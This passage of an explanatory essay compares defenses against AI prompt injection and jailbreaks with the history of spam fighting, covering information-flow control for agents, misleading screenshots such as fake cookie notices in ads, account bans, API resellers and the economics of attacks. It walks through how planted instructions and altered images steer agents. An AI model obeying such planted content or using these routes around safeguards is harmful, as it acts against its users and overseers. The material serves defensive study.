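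The defense hardly affected scores on three tests of ordinary ability. Those tests include school science questions, so they are weak evidence of how it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. The defense also does nothing about text-only jailbreaks. It needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't use it, although the model's developer can.

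### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent can send emails, buy things and change files, so a developer can monitor its actions as well as its words. This is especially useful against prompt injection, because the developer doesn't have to recognize the planted instructions if the agent lacks permission to carry them out.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted by its source. Anything the agent produces from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before the agent takes an important action, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced the decision. The same rule can cover text, pictures and recordings, since the label depends on the source.

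A strict version of this rule would stop an agent from doing much after reading an email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model, which can still pass an email along without reading it. To get information from the email, the main model can query a second model that has no access to tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check their email for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model reads the emails and tells the main model only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details, and the main model passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A planted instruction could still produce a false yes or a wrong date, but a one-word answer leaves almost no room for instructions to the main model.

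Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks for agents. An agent using GPT-4o with no restrictions carried out 152 planted instructions. With FIDES it carried out none, not counting three cases that the researchers thought the test had scored incorrectly. The table shows how much FIDES reduced the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

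| Type of task | No restrictions | Action limits without hiding data | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES reduced task completion by 16 to 46 percentage points. Hiding data recovered some of the completion lost to the action limits, except in travel, where the limits alone caused no loss. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden data, and switching to OpenAI's o1 model raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. The rule itself caused other losses, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the system is designed to prevent.

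Defenses can block more useful work when an agent has to change its plans. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such changes. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, such as a purchase that turns out to need a code from an email. With no defense, an agent using GPT-4o completed about 56% of the tasks while under attack and carried out 38% of the planted instructions. CaMeL, a system that fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. DRIFT, which allows some changes to the plan, completed 27% and let through less than 1% of the attacks.

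A more recent design avoids much of this loss by telling the agent why it blocked an action. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks which records each action depends on. If the agent tries to buy a product that it found in an advertisement, the system blocks the purchase and directs the agent to the user's order history. An agent using the open-weight model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of Li and colleagues' tasks and carried out no planted instructions. Compared with no defense, ending the task at the first violation cut completion by 36 points, while giving a specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points.

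Those results depended on rules written for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them using examples the researchers had checked by hand, and a company might find it hard to do this for every user request. Some documents also mixed planted instructions with information the agent needed, so tracking the source wasn't enough. In those cases, the system used a language model to check whether the text contained instructions for the agent, which brings back the errors of content inspection.

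Pictures create a further problem for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The same click might open a file or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had one model write a complete plan without seeing the screen, while a second model looked at screenshots and reported what was there. The plans had to anticipate many possible screens and averaged 213 lines of code. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this restriction, the restricted system completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% when given five attempts, but a real user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

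A planted instruction can't add a step to such a plan, but a misleading picture can still affect the steps already in it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They also altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the second model gave the wrong place to click. Checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking another model to confirm what it showed, didn't reliably stop these attacks. Action limits reduce what an attacker can do with a misleading image, but the model can still misread it.

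Action limits do much less against jailbreaks. FIDES treats the user's instructions as trusted, and Summers and colleagues say their system doesn't address jailbreaking. Both systems protect the user from outsiders, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If that user wants an agent to break into someone's computer, a developer who controls the agent's tools could still restrict its network access. But a user who runs the agent on their own machine can choose its permissions.

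If the user wants dangerous information, the model may not take any action that the developer could restrict. Malware has to act on the victim's computer, where a security product can catch it, but a model with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon. The developer can inspect the model's activations and its answer, but can't see what the user does with the information.

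## The case for judging the sender

A classifier can't distinguish a locksmith from a burglar if both send the same photo and question, but the two senders' past conduct may differ greatly. Supporters of reputation systems would therefore judge the sender's record instead of the request.

Disguising a message doesn't affect a judgment about its sender. A spammer can misspell every word or send the text as a noisy image, but the message still comes from a computer that sent a million like it yesterday. Similarly, an account with a history of abuse is just as suspicious when its next harmful request arrives as speech.

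Reputation still depends on detection, because a filter, a sandbox or a person has to recognize some of a source's items as bad. That record then counts against everything else from the source, including items disguised too well to detect. The attacker's best response is to switch to a source with a clean record, so the value of reputation depends on how hard it is to switch.

### Blocklists and botnets

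Early mail servers judged senders by IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. A spammer can write any name in an email's "From" line, but faking an IP address is much harder, because the receiving server has to send replies to it. Blocklist operators collect the IP addresses that send spam, and a mail server can check these lists before accepting a message.

However, an IP address is a poor way to identify a sender. MAAWG's *Trust in Email Begins with Authentication* (2008), a paper from an industry group that fights email abuse, notes that addresses change when a company moves its machines or switches internet provider. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, add that several organizations may share one address, so a single spammer can damage the reputation of all of them.

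Botnets made the problem much worse. A spammer with a few servers soon ends up on every blocklist, but a botnet provides thousands of hijacked home computers, many with no record of sending spam. When a blocklist adds some of them, the spammer can use others. Singaraju and Kang cite research in which two or more blocklists together identified only about half of all spam. That is still a good result for a quick lookup that doesn't involve reading the message.

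Singaraju and Kang also argue that good senders are easier to list than bad ones, because spammers come and go while legitimate senders usually last for years. But a list of good senders works only if spammers can't impersonate the senders on it.

### Proving who sent an email

MAAWG's paper divides the job of judging a sender into identifying who it is, checking that the identity is genuine, and deciding whether to trust it. A driver's license helps a shop assistant with the first two, but doesn't show whether the customer's check will clear.

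Email now has three common ways to check a sender's identity:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the sender's address against the list. Forwarding can break this, because the forwarding server usually isn't on the list.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature that only someone with the domain's secret key can make. The receiving server checks it with a public key that the domain publishes. The signature often survives forwarding.
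- DMARC connects these checks to the "From" line. SPF usually checks a return address that the recipient never sees, and a DKIM signature can come from any domain. A scammer could therefore pass both checks with their own domain while the "From" line shows a bank's. DMARC requires a domain that passed one of the checks to match the domain in the "From" line.

Spammers can set up authentication for their own domains, and Singaraju and Kang say spammers were among the first to adopt it. eWeek argued that this helped defenders, because a spammer with a verified name can acquire a bad reputation.

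### Gmail's reputation score

Google used this idea in Gmail, as Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, explains. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarizes how it worked. Gmail could authenticate about 74% of legitimate mail and 40% of spam, partly by guessing which servers belonged to domains that hadn't published an SPF record. It then gave each domain a score from 0 to 100, which was essentially:

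reputation = 100 × legitimate messages ÷ all messages from the domain

The counts came from the filter's earlier decisions and from users, who could correct those decisions by clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Suppose a domain has sent 1,000 messages and the filter classified 900 as legitimate. If users report 40 of those as spam and mark ten others as not spam, the count of legitimate messages becomes 870 and the domain's score is 87.

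Mail from a domain with a very low score, such as 5 or less, went to the spam folder. Mail from a domain scoring above about 80 went to the inbox, and a statistical filter examined the rest. Most domains scored near one end of the scale, so Gmail rarely needed the statistical filter for mail it could authenticate. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Buchheit (2007) quotes Taylor's figure of 98.2 for eBay, which was high enough to skip the statistical filter.

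Taylor was confident that domains with scores near zero were spammers, because users would otherwise have rescued their mail from the spam folder. But Taylor and colleagues later acknowledged that many users hardly ever look in their spam folders. A legitimate sender with a score of zero could therefore keep that score because nobody saw its mail.

According to Taylor and colleagues, spammers responded by sending spam through well-known free email services to exploit their reputations. Mail from these services passed authentication and came from trusted domains. The researchers describe spammers using software to open thousands of accounts. The services required each new user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, so the spammers passed the puzzles to people. Some were paid, and others thought they were unlocking a website.

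An email service can judge its own accounts, but it often doesn't learn whether recipients considered a message spam, just as an AI developer can't see what a user does with an answer.

### What Google's rules for bulk senders changed

Domain reputation can't cover mail that fails authentication, and domain owners were slow to adopt it. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) lists surveys spanning roughly a decade, in which between 37% and 54% of the most popular domains had an SPF record.

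Google eventually made authentication compulsory. It first required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, and Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* says unauthenticated messages fell by 75%. In February 2024, Google began applying stricter rules to anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says these senders must authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google also required them to publish a DMARC record, and withheld help with delivery problems from senders whose recipients reported more than 0.3% of their mail as spam.

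Unauthenticated mail to Gmail then fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, according to Google figures reported by tech360.tv. If both numbers describe the same drop, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

These are large changes in authentication, but they don't measure spam, because spammers can authenticate their mail too. The rules also let a domain's owner choose a DMARC policy of "none", which is a request that receiving servers take no action when mail fails the check.

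Scams did decline around the same time. Gmail users reported 35% fewer in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, according to Wen (2024) in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Wen, who works at Google, credits new security features, including a language model that blocked 20% more spam, and doesn't mention the sender rules. Google's figures therefore don't show how much spam the rules prevented, if any.

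### How Google judged downloads without opening them

Google published much better evidence about reputation for downloaded programs. Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, in *CAMP* (2013), describe Content-Agnostic Malware Protection, a system built into the Chrome browser. It was meant for malware that people download because someone has tricked them, such as fake antivirus software. CAMP judges a file without examining what is in it, as follows:

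1. The browser checks the download's web address against Safe Browsing, Google's list of known malicious sites.
2. It checks whether this type of file could harm the computer at all.
3. It looks for the website or the software's publisher on a list of trusted ones.
4. If none of these checks settles the matter, the browser sends Google a description of the download. Google replies that the file is benign, malicious or unknown.

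For the roughly 30% of downloads that reached the last step, the browser sent the file's web address, the server's IP address, and the same details for any pages that had led the user there. It also sent the file's size, hash and any digital signature, but not the file itself.

Google kept running counts for each website, IP address and block of neighboring IP addresses. They showed how many downloads CAMP had seen from that source over periods such as a day or a month, and how many were malicious. A sandbox supplied many of the labels. A typical rule combined two conditions:

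p ÷ n ≥ t₁ and n ≥ t₂

Here p is the number of malicious downloads, n is the total, and t₁ and t₂ are thresholds. If t₁ is 0.5 and t₂ is 10, an address with six malicious downloads out of ten would trigger a warning, but an address with one out of one would not, because one download is too little evidence.

Google chose simple rules over more powerful machine learning so that its staff could understand the system's mistakes. Any one of them could trigger a warning, but each was weak on its own. When thresholds were strict enough for 95% of warnings to be correct, a rule about websites caught less than 20% of malicious downloads, and a rule about IP addresses caught less than 15%. Together, the rules caught about 70%.

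### How well CAMP worked

About 200 million people used CAMP between February and July 2012. It handled 8–10 million requests a day and caught about five million malicious downloads a month that Safe Browsing had not.

CAMP's overall accuracy was 98.6%, measured against the sandbox's verdicts. But most downloads are harmless, so high accuracy is easy to reach. If 2% of requests were for malware, a browser that never warned anyone would be 98% accurate. CAMP's miss rate of about 30% is more informative.

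The false positive rate was about 1% for most of the period. Across all of CAMP's requests, that would mean roughly 90,000 warnings a day about files the sandbox classified as harmless. CAMP flagged 200,000–300,000 requests a day, so perhaps a third of its warnings were wrong by this measure. But the sandbox made mistakes too. Abu Rajab and colleagues took 1,100 files that it had passed, waited ten days, and found that 12% were each flagged by at least a fifth of antivirus products. Many of those were adware, which the sandbox ignored by design.

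CAMP also caught many files that antivirus products missed. When four products scanned about 8,400 files that CAMP had flagged, the best product detected only 25% on the same day, and all four together detected less than 40%. The products had no network access, so they couldn't use any reputation data their makers kept online.

A fake antivirus campaign in early 2012 shows why reputation helped. Over about two weeks, the attackers used more than 13,000 domains, half of which lasted less than seven minutes. They changed the file about every ten minutes, and only one of 40 antivirus products recognized a sample that Abu Rajab and colleagues submitted. Yet the whole campaign used five IP addresses. The researchers suspect that the attackers didn't bother to change these because few defenders blocked downloads by IP address. If so, attackers might change them more often once many defenders start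 blocking this way.

Google wasn't the first company to try this approach. In *Greetz from academe*, Aycock (2013) recalls a 2009 talk by Symantec researchers about detecting malware by reputation. One of the speakers was Nachenberg, whose 1997 article explained generic decryption.

### Why "unknown" was a useful warning

When the fake antivirus campaign began, CAMP had no record of its files or websites. It therefore classified the files as "unknown", and Chrome warned users that people didn't commonly download them. A file got this verdict if Google hadn't analyzed it, no trusted publisher had signed it, and neither the file nor the website was popular.

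Attackers with a bad record are easy to block, but constantly changing their files and websites leaves them with no record. Legitimate publishers have little reason to keep changing theirs, so the lack of a record is evidence against a download.

Abu Rajab and colleagues tested the strength of that evidence by following the websites that had served unknown files on one day in November 2012. The next day, 74% no longer appeared in CAMP's requests, which the researchers took as a sign that attackers had abandoned them. Some may have been small websites where nobody downloaded anything that day. Another 8% changed from unknown to clean over ten days, but when the researchers checked the most popular of these by hand, almost all had dangerous downloads. This is stronger evidence than the disappearances, although popular sites may not be typical.

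This harms honest newcomers. Someone who writes a useful program and puts it on a new website looks much like an attacker who has just moved to one. A website or publisher needed at least 90 days without any sign of malware to join CAMP's trusted list, and Google added the ones with the most downloads first, so a small developer might never get on it. A trusted signature would prevent the "unknown" verdict, but attackers can get signatures too, as the makers of the Recipe Lister malware did.

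Singaraju and Kang met the same problem when they designed a shared reputation system for email. If new senders start with a high score, spammers can keep opening new domains, but if they start with a low one, honest newcomers can't get their mail delivered. The system updates each score by averaging the old score with the sender's latest behavior:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × share of recent mail that is legitimate

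Scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the past counts. With α at 0.9, an honest newcomer who starts at 0 needs seven periods to pass 0.5. But if someone hijacks a sender with a perfect score and sends only spam, the score also takes seven periods to fall below 0.5. Setting α to 0.5 would expose the hijacker much sooner, but a spammer could also build a good score in two or three periods. A defender would want scores to rise slowly and fall quickly, which one value of α can't provide.

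### Account bans at AI companies

An AI developer that runs its own model can keep a record for each account and ban accounts that break its rules. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. In the table, the 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025), those for early 2025 from Anthropic's August update, and those for late 2025 from Anthropic (2026). The 2026 figures come from 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's July update.

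| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, while the number Anthropic overturned rose about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have begun banning people on weaker evidence or become more willing to admit mistakes.

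The 42,000 overturned bans probably undercount the mistakes, because some people who lose an account unfairly will open another or use a competitor's model instead of appealing. They are also a tiny share of the 11.4 million bans. If the people behind the banned accounts behave like spammers, they may have used software to create many of them and would have little reason to appeal.

The figures are weak evidence of how well bans stop jailbreaks. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, and the totals don't separate these bans from bans for dangerous requests. Calculating a miss rate would require estimating how many abusive accounts Anthropic never noticed.

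Bans also rely on other defenses to find abuse. For example, Anthropic compares uploaded images with hashes of known child sexual abuse material and runs classifiers to look for new material. In the second half of 2025, it reported 5,005 pieces of such content to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for these reports. An account that sends a cross-modal attack no classifier detects will keep its good record.

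### Making accounts harder to replace

A ban is only a small setback if the attacker can open a new account in five minutes. A developer can respond by linking accounts that probably belong to the same person. The fake antivirus campaign changed domains constantly but kept its IP addresses, and a jailbreaker might similarly open ten accounts with one payment card or send the same altered picture from all of them. The developer could then apply what it learned about one account to the other nine. It would have to be careful, because a whole university may share an IP address, and thousands of innocent people may send the same popular picture.

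Identity checks make it even harder for a banned user to start again. A developer could ask for a passport or a company's registration before giving access to its most capable models. Most people can't easily get a second passport, so a ban could apply to the person instead of the account.

A trusted-access program gives people with a good record more freedom. The developer refuses sensitive requests from ordinary accounts but allows some of them from people it has vetted, such as a security researcher who tests hospital networks. This is somewhat like how Gmail let eBay's mail skip the filter. Such a program could solve the locksmith's problem for locksmiths who apply, and could spare vetted scientists the wrongful refusals that strict classifiers cause.

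The developer would still need to guard vetted accounts against prompt injection, since a trusted researcher may unknowingly upload a picture with planted instructions.

### Stolen and resold access

Checks on accounts fail if the person using the account isn't the one who passed the checks. Someone who steals a password also gets the owner's good record, so a vetted account would be especially worth stealing. An attacker can also buy access from a reseller, who opens or steals accounts and passes other people's requests through them.

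On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model. Attackers can use open-weight models without any account checks, and resellers give them access to models that do have checks.

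Resellers cause much the same problem as spammers who used free email services. A reseller's account may send the developer a mix of requests from many customers, some of them harmless. If the developer bans the account, the reseller can move the customers to another. The unusual mix may help the developer recognize a reseller, but it also makes any one customer's record hard to follow.

The NCSC's warning shows that attackers use resellers, but not how often, because it doesn't separate resold access from open-weight models. Resale may still be a sign that account checks cause attackers some trouble, since they would have less reason to pay someone else for access if the checks were easy to pass.

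AI is also making attackers harder to recognize by their tools. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so security companies have more trouble linking one attack to the next.

### Privacy and people shut out

Records of people's past behavior contain private information. Abu Rajab and colleagues limited how much of it CAMP collected by judging most downloads on the user's computer. Google deleted users' IP addresses and the web addresses of their downloads after two weeks and kept only the counts for longer.

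An AI developer would find it harder to collect so little. It already receives every prompt and picture, and people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems. An identity check attaches a verified name to these conversations. A thief could steal the records, and a government could demand them. Anthropic has reported few demands so far. In the second half of 2025, it received two government requests for the content of users' conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It received 20 requests for other information, covering 55 accounts, and provided data for seven.

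Identity checks exclude some honest people too, such as those who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. A dissident may want help with a question that would be dangerous to ask under a real name.

The crudest checks judge people by the group they belong to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a jailbreaking risk that Anthropic considered minimal (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). Nationality is very weak evidence of whether someone will try to jailbreak a model, and the order would have shut out foreign cancer researchers along with foreign criminals.

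The order to block foreign access ended up shutting out Americans as well. Anthropic called it disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. Anthropic may have had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. The government lifted the restrictions after several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

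## The case for making attacks unprofitable

Supporters of economic interventions want to make attacks unprofitable, whereas bans and filters try to stop them one at a time. Most spammers are in business, and they will stop if spam costs more than it earns. A defender who can cut off their profits doesn't have to recognize every disguise. If a bank closes a spammer's account, the spammer loses the income from both noisy images and plain text.

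How hard this is depends on how much profit an attack makes, and for years nobody outside the spam business knew.

### What a million spam messages earned

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured sales from spam by taking over part of a spammer's operation. The Storm botnet sent its operators' orders to infected computers through other infected computers that acted as relays. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm began using as relays. They then changed the orders passing through these machines so that the links in the spam led to their own copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error page when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

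| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The 28 purchases averaged nearly $100 and would have brought in $2,731.88, so a million messages earned about $8:

$2,731.88 ÷ 347.6 million messages = $7.86 per million

If better filters had halved the number of messages that reached people, a million messages would have earned about $4. A spammer who spent $2 per million would have carried on with a smaller profit, while one who spent $5 would have started losing money.

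The $8 is a rough figure. With so few sales, the true average could plausibly be from $5 to $11. Some of the 28 customers might have changed their minds before paying, and others might have bought again later. Kanich and colleagues also warn against applying their conversion rate to other spam.

*The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, puts the retail price of sending spam at $60 per million messages. Mail servers accepted only 24% of the messages Storm tried to send, so its revenue was $8 per million attempted and $33 per million accepted. At the retail price, a customer would have lost money even if they paid only for accepted messages, and the pharmacy would have kept about half of the $33. These figures don't show that Storm's owner lost money, because the notes point out that a botnet owner's own costs are much lower than the price customers pay.

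Kanich and colleagues made a similar comparison with a retail price of just under $80 per million. They calculated that a spammer who hired a botnet for this campaign would have profited only if the price had been 20 times lower. Storm kept sending the spam anyway, so they suspected that its owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paying nobody for delivery. The pharmacy spam and the spam that spread Storm itself went to almost the same mix of email providers, which fits this explanation.

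In that case, Storm's main expense was probably paying two or three good programmers. The researchers extrapolated from relays that handled about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated that the whole campaign would earn $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy took its share. They concluded that spammers' margins might be thin enough for new defenses to hurt them. But their own figures suggest that halving delivery would have left about $875,000 a year, still enough to pay three programmers.

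Better filters at the largest email providers would have made even less difference. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one in 15,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Most of Storm's customers probably used email providers with much weaker filters. An attack can stay profitable as long as enough targets are poorly defended, no matter how good the best defenses get.

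### Why banks were hard to replace

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion. Defenders could therefore justify spending far more than spammers earned if they could find something spammers needed and couldn't easily replace.

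For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and traced them to 45 sellers of drugs, software and imitation luxury goods. Most spammers worked for these sellers on commission. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases from the sellers. Card issuers authorized 76 of them, 56 went through, and 49 orders arrived.

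Each purchase identified the bank that received the money. Only 13 banks appeared in the 76 authorized purchases, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. The 95% is an estimate, because the researchers bought from a sample of each seller's websites and assumed that the rest used the same bank. Their purchases supported that assumption, with two exceptions.

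Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar. Web hosting was just as easy to replace, since a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5–10.

Getting a new bank account took much more effort. Few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers, and those that did carried out checks that took days or weeks. Some middlemen let sellers use the middlemen's accounts, but the researchers couldn't find one that would provide service in less than five days. The researchers kept buying from the main sellers for four months after the study. Many of these sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

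### What happened when companies attacked the accounts

Companies whose products the sellers were counterfeiting soon began to use this weakness. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain how:

1. The company, or someone working for it, buys a counterfeit product from the seller's website.
2. The company reports the purchase to the card network, such as Visa, which looks up the bank that received the payment.
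3. The card network tells the bank to deal with the seller and threatens to fine it if it doesn't.
4. The bank closes the seller's account. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's income for three to six months to cover refunds, and the seller may lose that money.

The purchase costs a few tens of dollars, while the money held back can exceed $1 million. In all but a few cases, the account had stopped being used within 30 days of the complaint.

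McCoy and colleagues placed 676 orders with 40 sellers over about two years, and 429 succeeded. During that time, 233 of the sellers' accounts went out of use, 48 of them after a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same seller.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
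| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| All accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Across both kinds of product, only 10% of sellers stayed with the same bank after a complaint, compared with 36% without one. Complaints made much less difference to whether sellers stopped taking payments. No further purchase succeeded for 21% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. The rate was higher for software, but it rests on six accounts where purchases stopped, and about three would have been expected without complaints.

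The comparison wasn't randomized, because companies chose which accounts to complain about. They may have picked the sellers easiest to buy from or those doing the most damage. Other events also disrupted the sellers' banking. Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and counterfeit goods in 2011, and a Latvian bank used by several software sellers was caught in a banking crisis just as the software complaints began. Earlier that year, another Latvian bank had closed nearly all of its accounts of this kind without any complaint in the researchers' data. Such cases would make complaints look less effective than they were, because the "no complaint" group would include sellers who were under heavy pressure.

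The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011, one program told the spammers who advertised for it that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, a forum member reported that all the programs had closed, though at least two survived.

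McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because it targeted every seller, with a new complaint whenever one opened another account. Complaints against drug sellers were less consistent, and those sellers had a larger and more profitable business to defend. They still suffered, and one spammer wrote that Visa "is burning us with napalm."

### How the sellers fought back

A company can't trace an account unless its test purchase goes through, so sellers tried to spot test buyers. Fourteen drug sellers phoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a photo of the customer's driver's license or a prescription, blocked cards from particular banks, or sold only to existing customers. Some of the sellers who seemed to have closed may therefore only have been turning the researchers away.

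These precautions drove away real customers too. After one seller began asking for identification, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed.

Sellers also looked for gaps in the complaint process. Only a company whose brand was affected could complain, so two software sellers stopped offering one such company's products and kept using the same banks. Some drug sellers replaced Viagra with a generic version, although American customers were less likely to recognize the generic's name.

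Other sellers lied to the card networks. Each account has a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the drug purchases had the right one. After Visa singled out the codes for pharmacies, sellers began posing as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70% of the purchases had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. A bank could close such accounts for the false code alone, without waiting for a company to complain about its brand.

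A few sellers gave up on card payments and tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that this went badly for the software sellers. Cryptocurrency might work better now, because many more people know how to pay with it and payments can reach the seller without passing through a bank that a card network can fine.

### McColo and the return of spam

Cutting off spammers' hosting had a more dramatic effect, but it didn't last. McColo, a California hosting company, housed the servers that controlled several of the largest spam botnets. Its internet provider disconnected it on November 11, 2008, after a journalist asked questions, according to Help Net Security's *Major spam botnets yet to recover after host shut-down*.

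Spamhaus, which runs blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it.

Some people noticed little change in their inboxes after McColo was shut down. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton studied the mail arriving at a British internet provider and confirmed the drop in spam, but found that the size of the drop varied by detection method. According to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), some of those methods became less effective afterward. This is probably because much of the missing spam was the kind they had been good at catching.

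Spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, according to Google figures reported in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* (Hines, 2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery, using data from a different security company.

The shutdown had disconnected the botnets' controllers, but the hijacked computers were still infected. When McColo briefly got its connection back through another provider, Spamhaus saw those computers start sending spam again. The spammers needed only new servers, which were cheap and plentiful, or they could hire a botnet that McColo hadn't hosted. Four months of reduced spam was still a good result from disconnecting one company. The software sellers had a harder time because they had to replace something scarce, and their opponents went after each replacement.

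### Why computational postage would not have worked

Some people proposed charging senders a small fee for each email. Ordinary users would hardly notice the fee, but someone sending millions of messages could not afford it. One version required computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's mail server would reject any message without a solution.

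Suppose the puzzle takes ten seconds. A person who sends 20 emails a day would use a little over three minutes of computing time. A computer running all day could send at most 8,640 messages, far too few for a spammer with one machine.

But a spammer with a botnet doesn't pay for the machines' time. A botnet of 100,000 computers could still send 864 million messages a day. At the $8 per million that Kanich and colleagues measured, each computer would earn about seven cents a day. By Levchenko and colleagues' prices, a hijacked computer in Asia costs a cent or less, so it would pay for itself within hours. A Western one, at 20 cents, would take three days.

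A harder puzzle would cut the spammer's income further, but it would also hurt honest bulk senders. At ten seconds a message, a charity with a million subscribers would already need one computer running for 116 days to send a single newsletter, and it would have to buy its own computers instead of using other people's as the spammer does. The puzzles would also do little until most mail servers required them, and the MIT notes list both adoption and hijacked machines as problems.

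Charging senders money runs into the same difficulty. A writer at CircleID (2008) considered a charge of a hundredth of a cent per email, which comes to $100 per million and would wipe out an income of $8. He dropped the idea because botnets sent most spam, and the bill would therefore go to the owners of the infected computers. He thought most owners would owe too little to bother fixing their computers.

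AI developers already charge for heavy use of their models. Higher prices would deter an attacker who pays for access, but not one who uses a stolen account.

### What is scarce for someone attacking a model

A jailbreaker who uses a commercial model needs an account and a working jailbreak. Accounts are more like domains than banks, because an attacker can replace them cheaply unless the developer checks identities. A good jailbreak can be much harder to find.

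The best indication of the cost of an attack is Anthropic's test of its prototype classifiers, in which about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, that work would cost more than $150,000. But the prototype was too strict for a real product, and Anthropic's paid testers found serious jailbreaks in the more practical versions. Against separate input and output classifiers, they found about one per 53,000 attempts. The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of cost, since a person may spend an afternoon on one and a program may make thousands in an hour.

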